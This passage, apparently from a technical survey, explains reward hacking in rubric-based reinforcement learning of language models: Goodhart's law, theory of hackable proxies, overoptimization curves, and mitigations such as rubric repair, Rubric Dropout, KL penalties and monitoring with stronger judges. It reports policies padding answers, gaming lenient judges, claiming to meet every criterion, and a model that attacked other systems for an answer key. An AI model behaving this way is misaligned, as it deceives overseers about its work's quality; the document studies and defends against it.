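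A length penalty is appealing because a program can measure length exactly, and the medical policies in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained with one. Answers over 4,096 tokens lost reward in proportion to the excess, up to half a point at the limit of 8,192. But after training on the weighted sum, the average answer had 11,700 characters, or roughly 3,000 tokens of English, so a typical answer could grow to four times its original length without any penalty. A lower threshold would limit this growth sooner, but it could also cut useful advice from answers that need to be long.

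Shorter answers also don't necessarily have better-chosen content. In a test that limited both policies to 2,048 tokens per answer, DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the ProRubric policy's answer over the weighted-sum policy's in 83% of decided pairs in medicine and 79% in science.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also notes that recent HealthBench evaluations penalise longer answers, citing OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 and its 2026 paper *HealthBench Professional*. The size of the penalty can decide whether a policy seems to have improved. The policy of Mahmoud and colleagues gained 9.6 points on HealthBench while its answers grew by about 1,400 characters, so under a hypothetical deduction of one point per thousand characters it would keep 8.2 of those points. The smaller medical policy trained on the weighted sum in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gained 5.5 points while its answers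 grew by 8,700 characters, so under the same deduction it would score 3.2 points lower than before training.

A length adjustment reduces the reward for padding, but it treats a useful sentence and a useless one of the same length alike. It also doesn't penalize a short answer for errors the rubric doesn't cover.

### Looking for missing criteria

Developers can add criteria as faults appear instead of trying to foresee every fault. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can do better by updating an incomplete proxy during optimization than by keeping it unchanged from the start. Mahmoud and colleagues cite two rubric methods for the similar argument that criteria written before training miss behaviour that emerges later.

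*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes OnlineRubrics, a method that adds criteria during training. A language model compares answers from the current policy with answers from a reference policy and turns the differences into new criteria. If the policy had begun to bury its advice under background material, this comparison could produce a criterion that penalizes doing so. Rezaei and colleagues report improvements of up to 8% over training with fixed rubrics, on tests that include AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and GPQA. These tests measure general quality and knowledge, so they don't directly measure any reduction in reward gaming.

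The other is *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025), which trains a model to research a question with search tools and write a long, cited report. Its rubrics change along with the policy and can include information that the policy's searches have found. This suits research questions, because nobody writing a rubric in advance knows everything a search will find. In both methods, however, a new criterion depends on a language model detecting the fault. If the policy and the reference policy make the same mistake, comparing their answers won't reveal it.

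A developer can also look for gaps before training starts. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use one language model to attack a rubric and another to repair it. The attacker writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. The repairer revises the rubric if a judge confirms that the answer earns full marks and a separate judge confirms that the defect substantially lowers its quality. The revision is kept only if it reduces the bad answer's reward and a reviewer finds that it preserves the valid criteria. The process repeats for at most seven rounds.

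In one example, the original rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks where Paris is. A policy could still make a different false statement about Paris, so repairing a rubric can't make it cover every possible error. Most of the method's effect seems to come from better criteria rather than more of them, since the average rubric on one benchmark grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 items.

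Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Averaged over nine test sets, the repaired rubrics scored the better answer higher 77.09% of the time, compared with 73.97% for the best competing method and 70.11% for rubrics written in a single step. Accuracy fell to 71.69% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out bad answers, perhaps because some of the repairs penalised good answers for imaginary faults. It was 72.80% when the attacker wrote answers without trying to make them bad.

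They then trained three small models on rubrics for 2,000 WildChat queries. Their method, RubricArmor, gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. Both exceptions were for Qwen2.5-7B. On AlpacaEval, RubricArmor's win rate with that model was 39.64%, against 39.99% for the best competing method. After a correction for answer length, RubricArmor led by 33.64% to 31.89%, so the competing method seems to have owed more of its success to longer answers.

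Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this indirect evidence that their method reduces reward hacking, which is fair, since they didn't measure hacking itself. Many of the margins are also under one percentage point. The attacks are deliberately bad answers written by a language model, and training a policy for hundreds of steps may expose other weaknesses. Mistakes by the judge that confirms the defects can also end up in the repaired rubric.

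In September 2026, researchers at Meta started from examples of good writing instead. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), they removed a section, such as the abstract or the conclusion, from published computer science papers and compared a model's replacement with the original. Language-model judges preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. When a judge used a standard rubric, it scored the model's version higher every time. Training on that rubric would presumably have reinforced the model's existing style.

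As a remedy, *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) proposes expert-aligned rubrics, whose criteria are learned from pairs of expert and model texts. A rubric generator is trained to write rubrics that score the expert's text as far above the model's as possible. The policy then trains on those rubrics, and the generator looks for new differences between the experts' texts and the improved policy's. The cycle stops when the generator can't find any more. This could uncover qualities that nobody thought to list, if good examples are available, as they are for scientific papers.

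A criterion can separate experts' writing from models' without describing good writing. It might capture a punctuation habit or a fashion in the field, which the policy would then learn to imitate. Meeting the stopping rule shows only that the generator can't find any more differences.

Novaknown reports that the trained model improved substantially, and the Meta researcher Jason Weston claimed that "we've solved the AI slop problem". The human evidence for this claim consists of 38 judgments. In 18 of them, authors rated sections of their own papers and could probably recognise their own writing. Even if all 38 were independent and blind, an even split would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

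## Why quality falls as the score keeps rising

Training against a flawed rubric often makes answers better before it makes them worse. In one medical training run by Mahmoud and colleagues, the reference panel's score rose for 250 steps and then slipped, although the rubrics and the training judge stayed the same. Only the policy changed, and by then its answers looked quite different from its early ones.

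### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart noticed something similar in monetary policy. In the 1970s, central banks set targets for the money supply because it had been a good guide to the rest of the economy. The relationship then broke down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity of this kind "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (Goodhart, 2006). The blog post *goodharts law* (2018) reproduces an account in which he says he meant the remark as a humorous aside.

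In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise them. Each mechanism has a counterpart in rubric training.

| Variant | How the measure fails | Rubric example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score is quality plus error, so the highest scores are partly luck | The top answer of 16 is good, but the judge was also generous to it |
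| Extremal | The link between score and quality holds in ordinary cases and breaks in extreme ones | Longer answers to the parent are more thorough, until they reach 11,000 characters and bury the advice |
| Causal | The measured feature accompanies quality without producing it | Careful writers add disclaimers, but adding a disclaimer doesn't make an answer careful |
| Adversarial | Someone games the measure on purpose | A policy tells the judge that its answer meets every criterion |

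The last example fits only loosely, because a policy can learn to make such claims through reinforcement alone, without planning to deceive. Hacker-Opus, the model that attacked other systems to get an answer key, fits better.

### When a proxy is hackable

Goodhart claimed only a tendency. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it is possible at all for a proxy reward to rise while quality falls. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average quality of a policy's answers and $\tilde J(\pi)$ their average proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

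$$\tilde J(\pi) < \tilde J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi) > J(\pi')$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the reward and lowers the quality.

One of their examples is a weighted sum. A robot's proxy reward is one point for each room it cleans. If the owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1, 1.5 and 2, the proxy is safe, because any two rooms are worth more to the owner than any single room. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy is hackable. The robot earns 2 points for cleaning the attic and bedroom and only 1 for cleaning the kitchen, but the owner values the kitchen at 3 and the other two rooms together at 2.5.

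The robot in this example always cleans the same rooms, but a language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, so the condition for an unhackable proxy is much stricter. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can vary their probabilities freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. For a single prompt, a weighted sum would have to equal quality itself, apart from a change of scale.

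A rubric can rank answers correctly and still give a higher average reward to a worse policy. Suppose an empty reply to the worried parent has a quality of 0, the short answer 0.9 and the full answer 1. The fever rubric ranks them correctly, with scores of 0, 0.60 and 0.92. A policy that always writes the short answer has an average reward of 0.60 and an average quality of 0.9. A policy that writes the full answer 70% of the time and gives an empty reply the rest of the time has a higher average reward, 0.64, but an average quality of only 0.7.

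Practically every rubric is hackable by this definition, so the label doesn't help distinguish one rubric from another. The definition covers every pair of policies, even when training is unlikely to lead from one to the other, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. A less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes, is closer to what experiments measure. It applies to a proxy that correlates with quality under a reference policy, such as the untrained model. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has lower quality than the reference policy. The medical policies in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* come close to meeting this definition, since their appropriateness fell below the untrained model's.

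### Why noise alone doesn't lower quality

The simplest model of a flawed score is quality plus random error. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, the highest-scoring of 16 answers has a score of 2.50 and a quality of 1.25, because error accounts for half of the score. The highest-scoring of 1,000 answers has an average score of 4.58 and an average quality of 2.29.

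Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general rule. If quality $Q$ and error $E$ are independent and normal with a mean of 0, the expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}\,s$$

Noise in the judge makes quality rise more slowly as the score rises, but it can't make quality fall. Stronger selection for high scores widens the gap between score and quality, but quality still rises, so something other than noise must cause the fall.

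### What can turn the curve downwards

Rare but very large scoring errors are one possible cause. Suppose one answer in 1,000 happens to contain wording that makes the judge add 10 points regardless of quality.

| Answers to choose from | Score without the wording | Quality without the wording | Score with the wording | Quality with the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 2.62 | 1.23 |
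| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 8.26 | 0.97 |

A set of 16 answers rarely includes one with the wording, but a set of 1,000 does about 63% of the time, and then an answer with the wording wins. Quality falls because it then has little influence on which answer wins, even though the wording itself does no harm.

With 100,000 answers, about 100 contain the wording, and the best of these is good again, with an average quality of about 1.8. Quality stays low only if harder selection keeps turning up larger errors. This happens when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of answers scoring above a threshold returns to the overall average as the threshold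 rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality, higher scores go with lower quality among the top scores.

These theorems don't apply directly to a rubric score, which can't exceed 1, and Kwa and colleagues say a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. But errors in a bounded score can still outweigh any real difference in quality. In the science experiment with the missing derivation, the policy that merely claimed to meet the criteria got full marks, so no honest answer can score higher.

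Errors without heavy tails can also do harm if they depend on an answer's quality. Suppose a judge scores very good and very bad answers accurately but mediocre ones very inconsistently. The highest scores then go mostly to mediocre answers that the judge happened to overrate. Kwa and colleagues give a similar example. They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why training against reward models lowers quality, even though the reward models they tested seemed to have light tails.

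Training makes such errors more likely because it changes the answers. A rubric may reliably separate good answers from bad ones when all are about 3,000 characters long. But its author probably didn't anticipate an 11,000-character answer, or one made up almost entirely of headings, and the judge may never have scored one before training began.

The problem gets worse as the score nears its ceiling. Early in training, answers differ in important ways, such as whether they explain the fever. Once the judge passes almost everything, more of the remaining differences in score come from doubtful verdicts. GRPO standardises rewards within each group, so even these small differences lead to full-strength updates.

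### Rise and fall with reward models

Before rubric training became common, Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured how optimising against a reward model affects quality. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward model, as the standard of quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its labels. When they optimised a policy against a proxy, the gold model's scores for the policy's answers first rose and then fell.

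They described the curves as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. The gold score was

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

when they picked the best of $n$ answers, and

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for reinforcement learning. The constant $\alpha$ represents the initial benefit of optimization and $\beta$ the damage that builds up. With best-of-$n$ selection, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting value at twice that distance. In reinforcement learning, the peak comes at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it still held when they extended the experiment to 60,000.

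Larger proxies and more training data led to better gold scores. A larger policy started from a higher gold score but peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers to reward length, and keep rewarding it when it no longer helps.

### The same curve with rubrics

In August 2026, Yang and colleagues at Scale AI reported the same pattern for rubric rewards. They trained Qwen3-8B on *RubricHub*'s medical prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, the model answered 1,000 difficult HealthBench prompts. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers against physician-written criteria, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger reference judge that costs at least 20 times as much.

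Both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. On the training prompts, the reward averaged 98% between steps 400 and 600, so a developer who watched only that figure would have thought the training had almost completely succeeded.

The fall was much steeper in science, where the stronger judge's score on ResearchQA dropped from a peak of 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600.

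If the stronger judge were always stricter by the same amount, it would lower the whole curve but not change its shape. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's errors could instead have changed along with the policy's answers. But the answers also point to a real decline in quality. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

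*MetaRubric* reports a similar divergence for Qwen3-8B trained on HealthBench. A panel of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked the answers, and a criterion counted as met only if all three agreed that it was. The panel's score fell while the training reward rose, whether the training judge was GPT-4o-mini or the newer GPT-5.4-mini. The score doesn't fall in every run, though. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained with their stronger judge, the HealthBench score was still close to its peak at the last step.

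### Telling excellent answers apart

A rubric that gives nearly every answer full marks can't separate an excellent answer from a merely good one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that errors among the best answers do most of the damage. They consider a policy that maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the untrained policy $\pi_0$ (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the formulas of Gao and colleagues). The solution is

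$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training thus multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. The smaller $\beta$ is, the more strongly training favours the top-scoring answers.

For their theorem, Zhang and colleagues assume that the quality of the untrained policy's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The proxy converts quality into a score, and the scores are also spread evenly between 0 and 1, though perhaps in a different order. The trained policy then has an expected quality of

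$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,p(u)\,du, \qquad p(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}$$

where $q(u)$ is the true quality of an answer that scores $u$, and $p(u)$ is the density of such answers in the trained policy's output. The KL divergence is the same for every such proxy, so they all move the policy equally far. The table applies the formula to a correct proxy and to two proxies that reverse the order of half the answers. The untrained policy has an average quality of 0.50.

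| Proxy | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Worse half in reverse order | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Better half in reverse order | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

Errors in how the proxy ranks the worse half of responses hardly matter, but errors in the better half make quality rise and then fall during training, even though every score stays between 0 and 1. How far quality falls depends on how much of the top the proxy misranks. If it reverses the order of only the best tenth, quality ends up near 0.90 however strongly training optimizes the proxy.

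The theorem assumes that the score depends only on quality, so two equally good answers always get the same score. A rubric that gives points for a disclaimer violates this assumption. The result is therefore better evidence about where accuracy matters than about how rubrics fail.

Zhang and colleagues need excellent answers to improve accuracy at the top, but the untrained policy rarely writes them, so they take them from stronger models. GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt alone. The method scores all the collected answers with this rubric and gives GPT-4.1 the top two, which often tie. GPT-4.1 turns the differences between them into new or revised criteria, and the process repeats with the new rubric. In one medical example, GPT-4.1 separated two tied answers by adding a criterion that the answer must call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. For the worried parent,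 such a comparison might add a criterion that the answer must say the baby needs to be seen even if the fever comes down.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on rubrics from different versions of this process. The table gives the results for health prompts. The win rate is against Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model, and the HealthBench scores are percentages.

| Rubric | Win rate | HealthBench |
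|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 21.7% | 30.0 |
| Refined on one pair from a good model | 22.4% | 29.1 |
| Refined on one pair from an excellent model | 26.5% | 31.6 |
| Refined on four such pairs | 31.4% | 33.5 |
| Refined on four pairs from several excellent models | 34.4% | 35.1 |

GPT-4.1 also judged the win rates, to keep the standard of quality the same in training and testing. HealthBench, which physicians wrote, shows much the same order. The refined rubrics were still poor at ranking strong answers. They agreed with GPT-4.1's preference in 47.9% of high-quality pairs, up from 40.3% for the initial rubrics, though ties counted as errors.

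In longer training runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined rapidly. Policies trained on rubrics refined on several varied pairs also declined, but the decline began much later. The refined rubrics may still reward padding, because refinement mostly adds demands. For the health prompts, 16.7% of the rubric changes required answers to state or justify something explicitly, while 6.6% introduced penalties or prohibitions.

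### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues leave the rubric as it is and change which criteria count. At each training step, their method, Rubric Dropout, removes a random fraction $f$ of a rubric's criteria and computes the weighted sum from the rest. It always keeps at least three criteria. If $m_k$ is 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that is dropped, and $c_k$ is the judge's verdict, the reward is

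$$\tilde r = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

The method needs no extra judge calls, because the judge already marks the whole rubric in one call. Tests always use the full rubric. The idea comes from dropout, which switches off random units in a neural network during training so that the network can't rely on any single one.

All answers in a group share the same selection of criteria, called a mask, because separate masks could give identical answers different scores. Suppose a group contains two copies of the short answer, which meets A (urgent assessment) and B (why the fever is serious). If the first copy's mask kept A, C and E, it would score 10/16 = 0.63. If the second copy's mask kept B, D and E, it would score 5/11 = 0.45. Training would then favor the first copy over the second.

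Dropout doesn't change which answers the reward favours on average. Let $u$ be the points by which an answer exceeds its group's average, and $\delta_k$ the answer's verdict on criterion $k$ minus the group's average verdict. If the method dropped each criterion independently with probability $f$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[u] = (1-f)\,u_{\text{full}}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(u) = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

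Dropout adds noise, which is largest relative to the signal when an answer's lead depends on one criterion. With $f$ at 50%, the noise is as large as the signal for an answer that leads on a single criterion, but only a third as large for one that leads equally on nine. Yang and colleagues hope this slows the learning of tricks more than the learning of generally better answers, though they call it an intuition and not an established mechanism.

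The noise doesn't depend on which criterion produces the lead. If an answer is ahead only because it sends the baby to a doctor, its signal is as unreliable as if it were ahead only because of the disclaimer. Yang and colleagues suggest a version that never drops certain criteria, which would solve this for urgent assessment, but they haven't tested it.

Most runs lasted 600 steps, or about 1.3 passes through the data, so the policy trained on each prompt only once or twice. If dropout works by making rewards less predictable, it probably works mainly on generic criteria such as "well-organized", which recur across many prompts.

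### What dropout achieved

The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The middle columns give the stronger judge's peak score and its average score over steps 400 to 600. The overclaim fraction is the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini passes and the stronger judge rejects.

| Training | Peak | Steps 400–600 | Overclaim fraction | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, no dropout | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 | 98.0 |
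| Medicine, 50% dropout | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2 | 97.6 |
| Science, no dropout | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3 | 94.8 |
| Science, 50% dropout | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 | 95.7 |

Dropout slows the decline but does not stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. When Yang and colleagues extended the 8-billion-parameter runs to two full passes through the data, the policies trained with dropout stayed ahead of those trained without it.

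The gains in science are fairly convincing, because dropout helped at all three model sizes, by 2.1 to 7.0 points. The medical gains are smaller and less certain. Dropping 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of the criteria changed the average score by +0.6, +1.0, +0.4, +2.0 and −0.5 points. This uneven pattern could be partly chance, since nearly every setting had only one run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical model, which Yang and colleagues trained twice with 50% dropout. One run averaged 26.2, but the other averaged 23.1, about the same as the 23.2 without dropout.

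Yang and colleagues also tried POW3R, which shifts weight towards criteria on which a group's answers differ. It averaged 27.0 in medicine, below the 28.2 for training without dropout, and its overclaim fraction was slightly higher, at 42.2%. They suggest that the criteria with the most varied verdicts are often those the policy is learning to exploit. This is plausible, but the result comes from one run, and their version left out POW3R's smoothing between steps and balancing of categories.

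Ordinary dropout works less well when criteria overlap. Suppose the fever rubric has three criteria that one sentence about fluids can satisfy. If the method drops each criterion with 50% probability, it removes all three only 12.5% of the time, and otherwise the sentence still earns points. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording into blocks and drops each block whole, so the sentence would lose all its points about half the time.

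The grouping happens once, before training. A small language model converts each criterion into a vector, and the method links criteria whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.62. In a rubric about the typical age for nursemaid's elbow, a dislocation common in small children, one block contains three criteria that require the answer to say the injury becomes rare after age five. Another contains the two that require a brief, focused answer. Dropping that second block removes the rubric's main protection against padding for that step.

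Yang and colleagues report that Block Dropout beat ordinary dropout in both fields at every model size, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain, for the 4-billion-parameter medical model, depends on which runs they compared. They had two runs of each method and used the later ones, in which Block Dropout led 25.9 to 23.1. In the earlier pair, it trailed 25.1 to 26.2.

*RubricArmor* (2026) points out that neither form of dropout fixes the rubric itself. If no criterion covers dangerous doses of paracetamol, dropping other criteria won't make the policy avoid recommending them.

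### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, where the score is still a fairly good guide to quality. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score at any given distance from the starting point stayed the same, so the penalty worked much like stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

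A penalty also holds back useful changes, especially when the desired behaviour is rare. Suppose 2% of the untrained policy's answers recommend urgent assessment and 50% include the disclaimer, independently. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of each feature by $e^{g/\beta}$, where $g$ is what the feature adds to the reward, here 0.40 and 0.08. With $\beta$ at 0.2, 13% of answers would recommend assessment and 60% would include the disclaimer. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the figures would be 98% and 83%. A penalty strong enough to limit the disclaimer would also prevent the policy from learning to send the baby to a doctor. The medical experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* showed a similar trade-off, since the penalty that restored most of the lost appropriateness also prevented most of the learning.

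Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can fail completely when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed and unbounded. By producing an enormous error in a tiny share of its answers, a policy could raise its average reward by any amount while hardly changing its KL divergence or its average quality. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises quality without limit.

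Early stopping looks better than dropout on the medical results. The policy's best checkpoint scored 31.2% without dropout and 31.5% with 50% dropout, but the dropout run averaged only 30.1% over steps 400 to 600. Stopping the run without dropout at step 240 would have done almost as well as the best dropout checkpoint. On the science results, however, the best checkpoint with dropout scored 2.3 points higher than the best one without it. Each figure comes from a single run.

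It is difficult to know when to stop training, because the training reward doesn't show when quality peaks. Yang and colleagues could locate the peak only because the stronger judge marked 1,000 answers every 20 steps, or about 30,000 in a 600-step run. Dropout reduces the loss of quality from stopping too late. A developer can also train with dropout and keep the best checkpoint. The score of that checkpoint will be slightly too high, because choosing the best of 30 noisy measurements favours a lucky one.

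## Detecting gaming while training runs

Training pushes the reward up whether the policy writes better answers or only earns more undeserved credit, so the training score can't show when to stop. Wang and colleagues, who built the CHERRL experiments, write a judge's score as

$$J = Q + B + \varepsilon$$

where $Q$ is the answer's true quality, $B$ is the credit that comes from the judge's biases and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Reward hacking then means that the average of $B$ rises while the average of $Q$ stays level or falls. The training log records only $J$. If it rises by 0.1, the answers may be better by 0.1, or they may be worse by 0.1 and earn an extra 0.2 in undeserved credit.

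In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training judge's score peaked at the last checkpoint or the one before it. The reference panel's score also peaked near the end in runs with the stronger training judge, but it peaked in mid-training in runs with the weaker one.

Testing on held-out prompts, the usual protection against overfitting, doesn't help if the training judge also grades the test. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the scores GPT-4o-mini gave the policy kept rising on HealthBench too, where both the prompts and the criteria were new to the policy.

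### Measurements from outside the reward

| Measurement | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, word variety, common phrases | Padding and templates | False credit for ordinary-looking text | Almost nothing |
| Stronger judge, same criteria | Mistakes by the training judge | Faults that no criterion mentions | A strong model marks a sample at each checkpoint |
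| Other criteria, not used in training | Omissions that the new criteria cover | Gaps that both sets share | The same, plus writing the criteria |
| Comparison without a rubric | Faults that nobody listed | Faults that the evaluators also overlook or like | Two readings of each pair, to cancel the effect of order |
| Self-internalization gap | The point where the policy stops learning what the rubric asks for | Faults in the rubric | The policy's own computing time |
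| Agent that reads the logs | Visible habits that spread during training | Subtler changes in meaning | A few cents to a few dollars per run |

Having a stronger judge mark the same answers by the same criteria isolates the training judge's mistakes, because only the judge differs. Yang and colleagues made this comparison for every criterion at step 600 of their science run. The training judge, GPT-4o-mini, passed 89.5% of the criteria, while the stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, passed 46.0%. Claude rejected 43.4% of all criteria after GPT-4o-mini had passed them, and accepted only 0.1% that GPT-4o-mini had rejected. Random mistakes would have caused disagreement in both directions. But Claude being too strict would produce the same imbalance, so a comparison at a single step doesn't show which judge is wrong.

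Criteria from another source can reveal omissions, but only if they cover what was omitted. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical policy with their stronger judge, and the panel, working without a rubric, found a slight decline that the HealthBench total did not show. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, by contrast, HealthBench's consensus criteria revealed a large drop because they cover whether the answer suits the user.

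Comparisons without a rubric can reveal faults that nobody listed, but the results depend on the judges' preferences. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 preferred the untrained medical model on 73.0%, 72.4% and 68.0% of prompts, so the preference wasn't limited to one company's model. But in the science experiment of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one judge mostly preferred the trained model and another mostly preferred the untrained one.

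The easiest measurements to collect come from the training log. Yang and colleagues tracked policy entropy, which is low when the policy nearly always picks the same next word. Over steps 300 to 600 of the science runs, it averaged 0.295 without dropout and 0.347 with it, which fits the templates in the answers. But entropy is noisy from step to step, and it also falls when a policy becomes rightly confident. Length has a similar weakness. Medical answers grew to 4.1 times their original length under Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge and 2.8 times under the strong one, so a developer couldn't have told from growth alone which run had stopped improving by the panel's marks.

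Strong judges are affordable for monitoring because they mark far fewer answers than the training judge. Yang and colleagues list Claude Sonnet 4.6 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and GPT-4o-mini at $0.15 and $0.60. If each marking takes 3,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, using Claude to mark 1,000 answers every 20 steps of a 600-step run would cost about $720. Using Claude as the training judge for a million answers, roughly the number in one medical run of Mahmoud and colleagues, would cost about $24,000, compared with $1,050 for GPT-4o-mini.

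### Why diverging curves are better evidence than a gap

Yang and colleagues check whether the training judge's scores keep rising while the stronger judge's scores fall, since a fixed bias can't cause that divergence. They never interpret the size of the gap between the two judges.

The argument also covers judges that make mistakes at a fixed rate. Let $q$ be the share of criteria that the answers truly meet. If a judge passes a share $s$ of the met criteria and a share $f$ of the unmet ones, it passes

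$$f + (s - f)\,q$$

of all criteria. As long as $s$ and $f$ stay the same and $s$ is larger, this number rises and falls with $q$. Two such judges may differ greatly in strictness, but their curves always move in the same direction.

A widening gap between the two judges' scores is weaker evidence of gaming, because the gap can also widen when the policy improves. Suppose the training judge passes 95% of met criteria and 10% of unmet ones, while a stricter judge passes 70% and 2%. If the policy goes from meeting 20% of the criteria to meeting 60%, the training judge's score rises from 27% to 61% and the stricter judge's from 16% to 43%, so the gap grows from 11 to 18 points.

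When the curves move in opposite directions, at least one judge's error rates must have changed. The training judge's are more likely to have changed, because the policy was trained against it. But the stronger judge's error rates may also change as the answers change. If Claude started to miss relevant sentences once answers became very long, its curve would fall even though the policy still met the same criteria. This is why Yang and colleagues also examined the disputed criteria and the answers themselves. People could check the stronger judge directly by marking a sample of early and late answers and seeing whether its marks match theirs equally well on both.

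A single lower checkpoint is weak evidence of gaming, because small dips can be chance. In the weak-judge medical run of Mahmoud and colleagues, the panel's score fell from 0.379 at step 250 to 0.369 at step 300, returned to 0.379 at step 350, and then fell to 0.360 by step 450.

A rise in both the training reward and a panel's rubric score does not prove that the model is improving. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with a strong judge, the panel's rubric score closely followed the training reward, but the same panel preferred the untrained model when it judged without the rubric.

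### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measurement that needs no outside judge, called the self-internalization gap. A policy can follow the criteria directly when they are in its prompt, and training is supposed to make it write such answers when it sees only the user's question. The gap measures how far the policy still is from doing that.

At each checkpoint, the current policy receives 300 test prompts with the rubric added and an instruction to follow the criteria without mentioning them. It writes ten answers to each. The same policy then calculates how probable each answer is in two settings, first with the rubric in the prompt and then with the user's question alone. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens keeps long answers from dominating. If $o_{ij}$ is answer $j$ to prompt $i$, and $\ell^{\text{cond}}$ and $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$ are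 its average log-probabilities per token with and without the rubric, the gap for $N$ prompts and $K$ answers to each is

$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i,j}\left[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o_{ij}) - \ell^{\text{cond}}(o_{ij})\right]$$

Suppose the policy, with the fever rubric in its prompt, writes a 200-token answer that sends the baby to a doctor. Its log-probability is −120 with the rubric and −220 without it, or −0.6 and −1.1 per token, so the difference is −0.5. If training teaches the policy to recommend the doctor unasked, the second figure might rise to −0.8 and the difference to −0.2. The expected gap is never above zero, and a value nearer zero means that the policy writes more as it would with the rubric in view. (With the minus sign removed, the gap estimates a KL divergence, adjusted for length.)

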